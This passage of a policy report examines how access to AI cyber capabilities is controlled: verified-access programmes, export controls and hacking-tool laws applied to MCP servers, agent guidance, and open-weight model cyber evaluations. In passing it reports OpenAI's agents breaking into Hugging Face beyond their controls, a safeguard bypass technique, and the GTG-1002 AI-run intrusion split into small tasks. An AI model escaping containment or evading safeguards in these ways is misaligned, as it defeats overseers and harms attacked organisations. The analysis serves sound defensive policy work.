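OpenAI's criteria are also less objective than its April statement promised. Besides identity and intended use, OpenAI considers an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which could favor well-known security companies over competent but unknown ones.

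Companies have to make these decisions as long as no public body does, and published requirements are a clear improvement on invitations. Anthropic tells applicants what evidence to provide, lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, and grants a lower tier of access while it considers a higher one. But neither company's main guide mentions an appeal to anyone outside the company. An independent reviewer who could see rejected applications would make favouritism easier to detect, without forcing a provider to admit anyone it considered dangerous.

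### Approved accounts as targets

Verification makes some accounts much more valuable to steal. A thief with an ordinary customer's API key still faces the standard safeguards, but judging by Anthropic's test, a thief inside a Red Team account would have faced no blocks.

This is why the companies ask so much about logins and devices. A physical key protects against fake login pages, and a credential that expires in a week or less limits how long a thief can use it. OpenAI's list of permitted network addresses offers even stronger protection, because a credential copied to the thief's own server won't work there. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users reduce the number of people an attacker can target.

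None of these measures gives complete protection. Malware on a tester's laptop could send requests from an approved device and address after the tester has logged in. Companies that apply for the CVP also only have to "attest" to most security controls, meaning they promise to have them, so a careless firm could still leave an account exposed.

### What admission can't control

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares the CVP with the checks that banks make on their customers. A bank confirms a customer's identity, then learns what activity is normal for them. The comparison shows why verification should cover intended use as well as identity. Anthropic knows what a hospital's security team has said it will do, so it has good reason to investigate if the hospital's account starts attacking shipping companies.

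Misuse by penetration testers is much harder to notice because their normal work is attacking other companies, especially when there is no list of permitted targets to check against. Once Anthropic has removed the blocks, it relies on monitoring, the data retention that most members must accept, and its power to withdraw access.

Goller thinks the important controls are in the customer's own systems, but a dishonest firm can leave those out. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training should help when an honest firm's agent makes a mistake, though a dishonest user can state a false scope.

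GTG-1002's operators posed as legitimate security firms without having to prove it. Under the October rules, they would have needed a registered company, evidence of real testing work and people willing to go through identity checks. These requirements would stop most criminals and probably delay a state-backed group. A patient intelligence service could still set up a real testing company, serve honest clients for a year and then apply, or recruit someone at a firm that had already passed.

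Verification still has some value after admission, because the provider has the name, company and work record of any approved user who attacks somebody. As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have published a case of an approved customer misusing its access, or the number of customers it has refused or removed. The lack of known cases is not strong evidence that the checks work, because the programmes are new and their results are largely private.

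## How existing law treats dual-use hacking tools

Long before AI companies began vetting security professionals, governments were regulating hacking tools that both security testers and intruders use. Export controls limit who abroad can receive such tools, and criminal law punishes people who make or supply them for an attack. In both areas, lawmakers have to deal with dual-use programs such as port scanners.

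### Export controls on "intrusion software"

The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each country controls exports of them under its own laws. In December 2013, after reports that companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the members added items connected with "intrusion software" to the lists.

Under the definition, intrusion software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or alter how a program runs so that it carries out instructions from outside. The members placed controls on the systems and programs that generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, and on the technology (meaning technical knowledge) for developing it, but not on intrusion software itself.

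Spyware fits this definition, but so does much of what security researchers produce. An exploit written to prove that a flaw is real often has to get past a protection and make a program run instructions supplied from outside.

The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the controls in May 2015. The draft would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and the department planned to refuse most licences for products that could exploit previously unknown flaws. Companies and researchers sent hundreds of comments, most of them critical. A US researcher who found a flaw in a German company's product might have needed a licence to tell the company how an attacker could exploit it. An employer might also have needed one to share such details with foreign nationals on its own security team, because US law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside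 the country as a "deemed export". Licences take weeks to get, but people defending a network under attack need the information the same day.

The department never adopted the draft, and the US asked the other members to change the text. Some countries had already put the 2013 controls into force. In September 2015, Hewlett-Packard pulled out of running a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the complexity of getting licences in countries that apply the Arrangement.

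In December 2017, the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Incident response covers giving the people responsible for handling an attack the information they need. The members also limited the control on software that operates intrusion software to "command and control" software, and exempted programs that only install authorised updates.

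The exemptions depend on why someone shares the information and with whom. A researcher can send a description of an exploit to the software's maker without a licence, but may need one to sell the same description to a foreign broker. The exemptions less clearly protect two researchers in different countries who study an exploit out of curiosity, with no plan to report it.

### The US licence exception

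The US controls finally took effect on March 7, 2022. WorldECR (2022) quotes the department's reason for them, which was that the tools could be used for surveillance, espionage or disrupting networks. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2022), published that May, the department settled the details of an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). It allows most exports of the controlled items without a licence, depending mainly on who receives them. These are the main rules in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, part of the government's online copy of federal regulations, as of August 2026:

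| Recipient | Does ACE allow the export? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in a country under the strictest US controls, such as Iran or North Korea | No |
| A government body in a country of concern, such as China or Russia | No, apart from some exports to police, courts and national incident response teams in a few countries |
| A private company or person in China, Russia and certain other countries | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or if the recipient is a bank, insurer, medical institution or US subsidiary buying intrusion-related items |
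| Most other recipients | Yes |

An exporter cannot use ACE for any recipient if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a system without the owner's authorization. The test in the AI companies' usage policies is similar, but a careless exporter risks legal penalties instead of a closed account. Soliman, De and Nadadur (2022), in *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule*, explain that the Commerce Department added the same limit to its exception for encryption products to close a potential loophole.

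DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) criticised ACE as "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow set of exports. An exporter has to classify its product, find out what the customer will do with it, and sometimes investigate who owns the customer, because a foreign airline, for example, counts as a government body if a government owns 25% of its voting shares. A two-person testing firm probably doesn't have the lawyers that a large security company has for this work, so it is at a disadvantage here, as it is when it applies for verified access.

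### Would an MCP scanner need a licence?

A server that wraps an ordinary port scanner almost certainly falls outside these controls, because the scanner neither makes the target run outside instructions nor controls software that does. Connecting it to an AI agent through MCP doesn't change that. A server that gets exploits past security software and then controls the compromised machines is much more likely to need a licence.

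Even that server usually isn't controlled if its developer publishes it. US export rules don't apply to most software that anyone can obtain and pass on freely, including code posted on a public website, though some encryption software must meet extra conditions. The Wassenaar lists similarly exclude software in the public domain. A developer who posts an attack tool online therefore needs no licence, even if a foreign intelligence service downloads it, but a company that sells the same program privately to a customer in Shanghai might need one.

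The exemption is essential for open-source development, since nobody could check the nationality of everyone who downloads a file. But it also covers the kind of tool that GTG-1002 mostly used.

Hosted tools are another gap in export controls. The Commerce Department has traditionally held that a foreign customer who uses software on a company's server, without downloading it, hasn't received an export of that software. A remote MCP server works this way. For example, the customer's agent can send it an address and get back a list of open ports. The 2026 US export controls on an AI model were a separate measure.

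### The British offence: intent and belief

Most laws against hacking tools follow the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime. It requires countries to punish people who make, sell or distribute programs designed or adapted "primarily" for computer crime, if they intend someone to use the programs to commit such a crime. This doesn't cover authorised testing or the protection of a computer system.

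Britain's version is section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2006. It applies to any "article", and UNODC's *Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in offence* reproduces the definition, which includes any program or data in electronic form. An MCP server is therefore an article, and so is a list of stolen passwords. Since nearly everything qualifies, guilt depends on the person's state of mind. Under the current text, *Computer misuse offences*, a person commits an offence by:

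- making, adapting, supplying or offering an article, intending it to be used in a computer crime;
- supplying or offering an article, believing that it is likely to be used in one;
- obtaining an article, intending to use it in one or to supply it for one.

The 2006 version of the offence, *Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in computer misuse offences*, covered obtaining a tool only if the person meant to supply it. Until Parliament widened that part of the offence, it did not cover someone who downloaded a password cracker for their own attack.

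The "believing" offence worries honest developers most, because anyone who publishes a popular scanner can be sure that somebody will eventually misuse it. If that were enough for a conviction, almost every developer of security tools would be a criminal. The Crown Prosecution Service discourages this reading in its guidance. It reminds prosecutors that a legitimate industry makes such tools, and tells them to consider whether the developer made the tool mainly for crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels and whether many people use it lawfully.

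Under the guidance, Nmap, a widely used port scanner, would pass easily. A new MCP server that automates exploits and has twelve users would pass less easily, even if all twelve are professional testers. The guidance is only advice to prosecutors, and a court could take a stricter view.

### The German offence: the program's purpose

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code, in force since 2007, punishes people who prepare certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or distributing programs "whose purpose" is to commit them. Before it passed, the legal scholar Stuckenberg warned parliament in *Stellungnahme* that a program's suitability for crime must not be enough for punishment, because criminals can use even harmless everyday software.

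Three people challenged the law before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court: a manager of a company that did penetration tests, a professor who gave scanning tools to students, and a Linux user worried about having Nmap on his computer. In BVerfG's *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the court declined to hear their complaints because the law didn't threaten any of them, an explanation that gave them most of what they wanted.

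The court distinguished a program's purpose from what it can do. It held that section 202c covers a program only if the developer wrote or modified it with the intention of committing a computer crime. There must also be external evidence of that intention, such as the program's design or advertising plainly aimed at illegal use. The section therefore does not cover dual-use tools such as Nmap, even if they are especially suitable for attacks.

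The testing company also used malware from dubious internet forums, which the law could cover. But the law's second requirement is that the person be preparing a crime. The company tested systems only with their owners' consent, so the court found that it was not preparing a crime and could obtain the malware legally. The court advised the company to reduce any remaining risk by keeping thorough records of its procedures and of each client's permission.

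Under German law, a person has the required intent if they expect that someone may use the program for a crime and accept that outcome, even if they don't want it. The court gave the example of someone who posts malware freely on the internet and can no longer tell who is getting it. Publishing a tool therefore frees it from US export control but can help convict its author in Germany if the tool was made for crime.

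The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that a program's purpose always depends on the context in which someone uses it. This is true of a port scanner, but less true of a program that encrypts a victim's files and displays a ransom demand. The court's approach protects port scanners and still allows the law to cover ransomware.

### Who would be liable for an MCP server

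The table applies both offences to people who make or use an MCP server.

| Person | UK, section 3A | Germany, section 202c |
|---|---|---|
| A developer who publishes a server for a plain scanner | Liable only if they intend its use in a crime or believe that is likely | Not liable, because the tool is dual-use |
| A developer who publishes a server built and advertised for break-ins | Probably liable | Probably liable |
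| A security firm that obtains the break-in server to test a consenting client | Not liable | Not liable |
| An intruder who downloads the plain scanner server for an attack | Liable for obtaining it | Not liable for the download, but liable under other sections for a break-in |
| An intruder who writes a server for their own attack | Liable for making it | Liable if the server's design or other outward evidence shows its criminal purpose |

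The last two rows show a weakness in the German approach. A server that passes scan requests to Nmap looks much the same whoever writes it, so an intruder's version might show no sign of its purpose. The developers of GTG-1002's framework would be easier to prosecute because they built it to run whole intrusions. British prosecutors can rely on messages or a list of targets, so the program itself doesn't have to look criminal.

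Neither offence fits a case where an honest administrator's agent writes its own scanner and enters a supplier's network, because no person intended or expected a crime.

British law is harder to apply to model providers. If a model writes an exploit for a customer, the provider has arguably supplied an "article" in the legal sense. The provider would be guilty only if it believed the customer was likely to commit a crime, and the checks it makes before granting verified access are good evidence that it did not believe this. No British court appears to have decided the question.

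### Function, intent and recipient

A rule based on a program's function is the easiest to apply, because anyone with the code can check what the program does. This approach went wrong in 2013 because a researcher's exploit and a spyware company's exploit do the same things. A rule covering every tool useful for intrusions would also include port scanners and most coding agents.

Intent distinguishes administrators from intruders much better than the tools they use. But investigators can usually establish intent only after an attack, and only if they can identify the attacker. Intent is therefore a good basis for punishing attackers but doesn't help much in deciding whether to run a scan that someone has just requested.

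A supplier can check the recipient in advance only if it has some contact with them, which a developer who posts code online does not. The operator of a hosted scanner does have contact with its users, and could adopt ACE's final condition by refusing a scan when it has reason to know that the target's owner hasn't agreed. ACE improves on the 2015 draft because it uses all three tests. Function determines which items are controlled, while the recipient and the expected use determine whether they need a licence. Using all three also creates the complexity that DLA Piper complained about.

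### Effects on research, and the reforms so far

The evidence that these laws hold back research is mostly testimony. Four years after the German ruling, members of a Bundestag (2013) inquiry still wanted to address uncertainty at security firms and universities. The German Informatics Society argues in *Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts* (Lobbyregister, 2026) that section 202c leaves researchers to prove that their work is legitimate, which is difficult. In Britain, industry groups told The Record that some firms send sensitive research through countries with clearer laws (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*). These groups have an interest in looser rules, and nobody seems to have measured how much research the laws prevent.

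Laws on access often pose a greater legal risk to researchers than laws on tools. heise online's *CCC* mentions the Modern Solution case, in which a German court convicted a programmer. The charge was unauthorised access to data under section 202a, so the 2009 ruling on tools did not help the programmer.

A draft bill from the German Justice Ministry, BMJ (2024), aimed to separate security research clearly from crime. It would have protected people who gain access to find a flaw and report it to someone who can fix it, and raised penalties for serious attacks. It did not change section 202c, according to Kipker in *The new cybercriminal law*. The governing coalition collapsed the month the draft appeared, and the bill went no further. The next coalition promised "legal certainty" for researchers, and in 2026 the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for protecting them from prosecution,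 as heise online's *Hacker Paragraph* reports. The car industry's association also wants the work to resume, according to Elektroniknet's *»White Hat Hacking«*. In August, Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) published the Informatics Society's proposals in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, and Rudl (2026) was still calling the reform overdue in *Raus aus der Grauzone*.

The British government announced in May 2026 that it would amend the Computer Misuse Act. People briefed on the plans told The Record that the new legal defence would cover only scans of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, before confirming that it was real. They would also have to be British nationals with an accreditation that about 300 of the nearly 70,000 people in the industry hold. The government is reportedly worried that a broader defence would give criminals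 legal cover. Industry groups reply that Germany, France and the US have less restrictive laws and no reported trouble prosecuting criminals. However, many Germans are asking for the same kind of reform in their own country.

The proposed defence might not protect an accredited tester who asks an AI agent to scan a system, because researchers would have to conduct tests personally and the government hadn't addressed whether an agent's work would count. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7, quoted in Computer Weekly, said that the 1990 Act's provisions on unauthorised access were never designed for automated scanning and "agentic red-teaming". A defence limited to scanning also wouldn't help a developer accused under section 3A of supplying a tool.

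On December 9, the government repeated its promise in a national cyber plan. The Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of “national reckoning”* (2026) describes a legal defence that would let security companies "test organisations' defences without fear of prosecution", which sounds broader than scanning. But according to Martin's *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan*, the plan doesn't specify who would qualify or what safeguards would apply.

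## Government standards and rules on AI access

Lawmakers wrote the rules on hacking tools with human hackers and software exporters in mind. Governments now also address AI models and agents directly, mostly through voluntary guidance. The table sorts the main measures by control point and includes a proposal OpenAI made to governments.

| Control point | What the measure asks | Status in early December 2026 |
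|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Agree on standards for agent security, identity and authorization, with NIST's help | Voluntary |
| Tool servers | Limit access, check inputs and log calls, as the NSA's paper on MCP advises | Voluntary |
| Organisations that run agents | Restrict what agents can do and start with low-risk tasks | Voluntary |
| Providers of the most capable models in the EU | Assess and reduce the risk of major cyberattacks, and report serious incidents | Binding |
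| Providers of the most capable models in the US | Give the government early access to new models, and hire outside auditors | Voluntary |
| Anthropic | Withdraw two models under US export controls | Binding from June 12 to July 1, 2026 |
| Cloud companies | Verify the identity of foreign customers | Proposed in 2024, apparently never adopted |
| Everyone from the model's developer to its user | Secure the systems they control | Proposed by OpenAI |

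### Advice for organisations that run agents

Six cybersecurity agencies, two from the US and one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, jointly wrote the guidance *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NCSC-NZ, 2026). The NSA announced it on April 30 (NSA, 2026). It covers AI agents from design to daily operation and addresses both attacks on agents and harm from their own behaviour.

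The law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, highlights three risks. Agents inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them, give attackers more ways in, and make it harder to hold anyone accountable. The agencies recommend building in security controls from the start and deploying agents gradually, beginning with lower-risk tasks.

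The administrator's employer could follow this advice by first letting its agent read firewall logs, then scan one test machine, and only later scan the whole company network. A mistake in the first weeks would do little damage. Gradual deployment offers less protection against planted instructions, because an agent that has behaved well for three months can still follow them.

A company can legally ignore the guidance, but if a hijacked agent leaked a customer's data, the customer could cite the guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

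Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published voluntary guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. It asks companies to limit an agent's tools and permissions in advance, make people accountable for what the agent does, add technical controls, and help users understand their responsibilities. The framework also covers automation bias, people's tendency to trust a system too much once it has worked well. The Claude Code experiment, in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, suggests that this bias is a serious problem.

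Small developers can adopt just the parts of this advice that fit their product, which takes little effort. Following all of it would be harder because someone would have to test the agent and keep and read the logs.

### NIST's work on standards for agents

In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation presented an Agent Standards Initiative at a summit in India. It covers the security, identity and authorization of AI agents. According to Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the center also planned to ask people in education, healthcare and finance what was stopping them from adopting agents.

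The standards for agents are to be voluntary. The center's acting director compared them to the colour of brake lights, saying the industry agreed on red through NIST without a government mandate. US federal safety rules do require red brake lights, so the example suggests that a voluntary standard for agents could later become compulsory.

A Google DeepMind representative on the same panel drew a lesson from HTTPS, the system that encrypts web connections. In the early 1990s, people thought it absurd to enter a credit card number online, and HTTPS helped change their minds. But HTTPS confirms only that a browser has reached the site named in its address bar, and fraudulent sites use it too. With a standard for agent identity, the operator of a hosted scanner could likewise learn whose agent was calling, but not whether the target's owner had agreed to the scan.

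Surapani and colleagues propose a more demanding test. An agent's important actions should be traceable to a human, stay within what that human delegated, and also be open to challenge afterwards. They reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that reliably met all three conditions. One of the main gaps was a lack of limits on the combined effect of an agent's permitted actions. GTG-1002 exploited a similar weakness by dividing its attack into small tasks.

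Their test mainly protects the person who delegates the task, not the owner of a machine that the agent scans.

### What the EU requires of model providers

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce serious risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

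These duties took effect in August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The details on cyberattacks are in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives providers a straightforward way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must assess every model in this group for four kinds of risk, including "cyber offence". They must consider whether the model could make large attacks much easier, for example by finding flaws and writing exploits automatically. They must also consider what tools the model can use, so testing it only in a chat window isn't enough.

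The code suggests several safeguards, including filtering requests and answers, and limiting early access to vetted users. The verified-access programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI are examples of such limited access. The code also suggests supporting safer ways for agents to identify themselves and communicate, which could in principle include changes to MCP.

A signatory must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A regulator would therefore learn quickly of an attack like GTG-1002's if the harm were serious enough. Anthropic took longer than either deadline to map that operation, so its first report would have been incomplete. The reports cover incidents and safeguards, and providers don't have to keep a record of what each customer scanned.

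Small developers bear little of this cost directly. A company that builds a scanning agent on Claude is not the provider of the underlying model. Under the Commission's guidelines, even a company that retrains someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Small firms are more likely to be affected indirectly, when a provider tightens its filters to satisfy the regulator and blocks more of their legitimate work.

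### The US order on early access

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2, 2026. An earlier draft would reportedly have asked developers to share new models with the government for up to 90 days. The draft was withdrawn on May 21 after Trump raised concerns that it would put US companies at a disadvantage against Chinese competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

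The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), shortened this period to 30 days. The process has three steps:

1. Government agencies measure a model's cyber abilities with classified tests, and the director of the NSA decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
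3. The developer and the government together select the partners who get early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order left the agencies to decide how capable a model must be to count as covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. It also notes that the government would hold sensitive details about many models, which could make government systems a target.

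Testing a model before release can show that it writes working exploits, but not who will later connect it to a scanner or whose machines they will scan. Such testing is therefore most useful for deciding how strict a provider's other safeguards need to be.

The order also tells the Treasury Department to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. One of its tasks is to "deconflict" scanning so that participants don't interfere with each other. If the clearinghouse kept a list of who had permission to scan which systems, a hosted scanner could check requests against it, which would supply the record of consent that MCP lacks. The order doesn't ask for such a list, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

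The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Defenders like these can struggle to qualify for verified access.

Prosecutors must give priority to cases where someone uses AI to break into a computer. This requirement creates no new offence, so it will do little to deter attackers whom US police can't reach.

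Government officials can contribute more by helping decide who may test critical systems, as they do in reviews for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier. An official who works with power companies can find out more easily than an AI developer whether a utility really wants its network tested.

### Nineteen days of export controls

The Commerce Department went much further on June 12, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The department was concerned about the bypass technique that Fable 5's new classifier later blocked. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until July 1.

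Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans lost access too, probably because Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign. A provider that had already checked its customers' nationality could have complied without shutting everyone out. The action seems inconsistent with the department's traditional view that using hosted software isn't an export.

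One clear advantage of export controls over the June order is that companies can't opt out. But they are a crude way to prevent misuse because they cut off hospitals along with criminals. There is also little sign that they took away a model attackers were using, since the attackers in Anthropic's September report had used Claude models that the controls did not cover. A stronger case for the controls is that they gave Anthropic time to fix the safeguards before attackers moved to the better models.

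### Whether this amounts to licensing

The June order explicitly states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the order could hardly have authorised one, because the president would have needed a statute to create such a requirement and the order doesn't invoke one.

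Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) that the government has created a "de facto" licensing system. He sets out the evidence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He accepts that no single step creates one, but argues that the steps together do.

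His best evidence is what OpenAI did after the government acted against Anthropic. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. OpenAI could legally have refused to wait, but it had just seen the government act against Anthropic.

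Critics with different politics had reached the same view earlier. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, argues that the supposedly voluntary programme was in fact involuntary. A more cautious legal analysis on Mondaq suggests that participation may become nearly mandatory because refusing could damage a company's reputation and attract national security scrutiny.

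The order's denial of licensing is accurate about the order itself, which gives nobody the power to block a release. But the government already had export controls, and within two weeks it showed it was willing to use them. Licensing is therefore a fair description of what the largest US developers face, although the evidence comes from two companies in one summer. The term would be an exaggeration for the thousands of developers who build tools and agents on other companies' models.

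The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, and it was still secret when Conner wrote in mid-October. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Under a conventional licensing system, applicants would at least know what they had to do. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the current administration's approach an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

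Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner points out that the government could let one company release a model while holding back a competitor's, or give only one political party early access. He offers no evidence that this has happened, and he concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the president temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

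In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, Kristian Stout welcomes the order for treating AI as a security issue without requiring "a federal permission slip" for every model, but warns that the review could favour established companies. A start-up with its first covered model would have less experience with security agencies than Anthropic or OpenAI, and a month's delay could cost it a larger share of its income.

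### Outside auditors by the end of the year

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) also made voluntary commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with Trump on September 29. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

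Auditors could help with monitoring and verified access, where outsiders currently depend on the companies' own figures. An auditor given a sample of flagged sessions could estimate how many honest users a classifier blocks. Auditors could also review rejected applications to the verified-access programmes, which have no independent reviewers. These uses depend on the standards, which are due a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. Small developers have no duties under the accord.

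### OpenAI's proposal to cover the whole chain

OpenAI published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint for cybersecurity policy, on October 21, 2026. In it, OpenAI asks governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers of frontier models, inference providers (services that host and run models), deployers (organisations that serve models or AI applications to end users) and users.

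OpenAI's proposal would be a large change, because most existing measures focus on the model's developer. Suppose a start-up offers a security assistant that runs an open-weight model on a hosting company's servers and connects to a port scanner through MCP. The model's developer may never learn that the product exists. Under the proposal, the hosting company would be responsible for the servers, the start-up for its application, and the customer for the accounts and machines it connects to the assistant.

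OpenAI bases its case on a "defender's window", a limited period in which defenders can use advanced AI to strengthen their systems before the same abilities spread widely among attackers. It also cites its own agents' break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for stronger industry-wide standards. The incident supports duties for developers, since OpenAI's controls failed to contain its models, but it is weaker evidence for duties on users because no outside customer was involved.

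A duty to secure one's own systems would apply to organisations whose agents an attacker could hijack. It would do much less to stop an intruder who runs a private agent, because the intruder's own systems might be secure. To limit deliberate misuse, the law would also have to require hosting companies and deployers to watch for attacks by their customers.

Regulators would also need records to inspect. For the start-up, these would probably be a list of who could use the scanner, the agent's permissions, and a log of tool calls with their targets. The log would help investigators after an attack, but it would also be valuable to attackers if stolen, since it would show which of the customers' machines had open ports.

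The cost to small developers would depend heavily on how lawmakers defined a deployer. A large company can assign compliance to its existing security staff, while a two-person start-up might have to pay for an audit before it had any revenue. If the definition covered individuals who serve an AI application to end users, it would include a hobbyist who lets a few friends use a home-made agent. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting small services that can't run commands or contact systems chosen by the user. OpenAI would benefit from broad duties, because it could afford them more easily than most companies that host open-weight alternatives to its models.

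### Identity checks for cloud customers

Attackers who run their own agents still need computers, and many rent them from cloud companies. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules that would make US cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added reporting on the training of powerful models. The department published a draft rule covering both in January 2024.

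The draft applied to US companies that rent out basic computing resources such as processing and storage, and required them to make their foreign resellers comply too. The companies would have had to verify each foreign customer's identity, record the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and internet addresses, and keep these records for two years after the account closed. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

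The rule appears never to have taken effect. The Congressional Research Service notes that Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. Trump's 2021 order on identity checks stayed in place, but as of early December 2026 the Commerce Department does not seem to have issued a final rule.

Identity checks would have helped in some of the cases described earlier. An investigator who traced an attack to a rented server could have asked the cloud company who was paying for it. The checks would also have made it harder for a banned customer to open a new account under another name. However, the reporting duty covered training a model, which most attackers don't need to do. If someone had rented a server to run an existing model and a port scanner, the cloud company would have recorded their identity but would not have had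 to report them.

The records would not have included tool calls either. A cloud company can observe network traffic from a machine it rents out, but an MCP call between two programs on the same machine may never cross the network. The company could notice a scan of thousands of addresses and ask the customer about it without knowing the customer's nationality.

A small hosting company would have needed a system for checking identities and keeping the records safe, with fewer customers than a large company to share the cost. Foreign developers would have had to hand over personal details even to rent a cheap server for a harmless tool, and some would have chosen a provider outside the US instead. American customers might also have faced extra questions, because a company has to find out who is foreign before it can apply a rule only to foreigners.

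A narrower rule would apply these identity checks only to customers who rent enough computing power to run many agents on a strong model. That would spare most hobbyists, although an attacker could divide the work among several small accounts. Identity checks would fail altogether against intruders who use other people's servers. When the suspected China-linked group installed open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, such checks would have identified only its victims.

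## Open-weight models, stolen accounts and private tools: where access controls stop

An attacker who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, has no provider to refuse a request or close an account. An attacker who steals a company's AI key still uses a provider's model, but the provider's records show the company's name. Either attacker can connect the model to tools that no directory lists.

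### How far open-weight models trail

Closed models, which companies serve only through their own systems, have so far stayed ahead of open-weight ones at cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this lead by comparing the release dates of open and closed models that perform about equally well. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lead at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

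The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

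Later that month, British and American government testers at UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the strongest US models reached step 28.5. Given 41 browser flaws, it never produced an exploit that could run any code the attacker chose, while the strongest US models did so for 20 on average. But Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, three months after AISI reported the first completion by any model.

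According to the security testing company Irregular, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on a benchmark of long attack scenarios at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of the scenarios in early 2026, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 could also solve some.

Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier on a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that the lag in general ability has been shorter, averaging four months since January.

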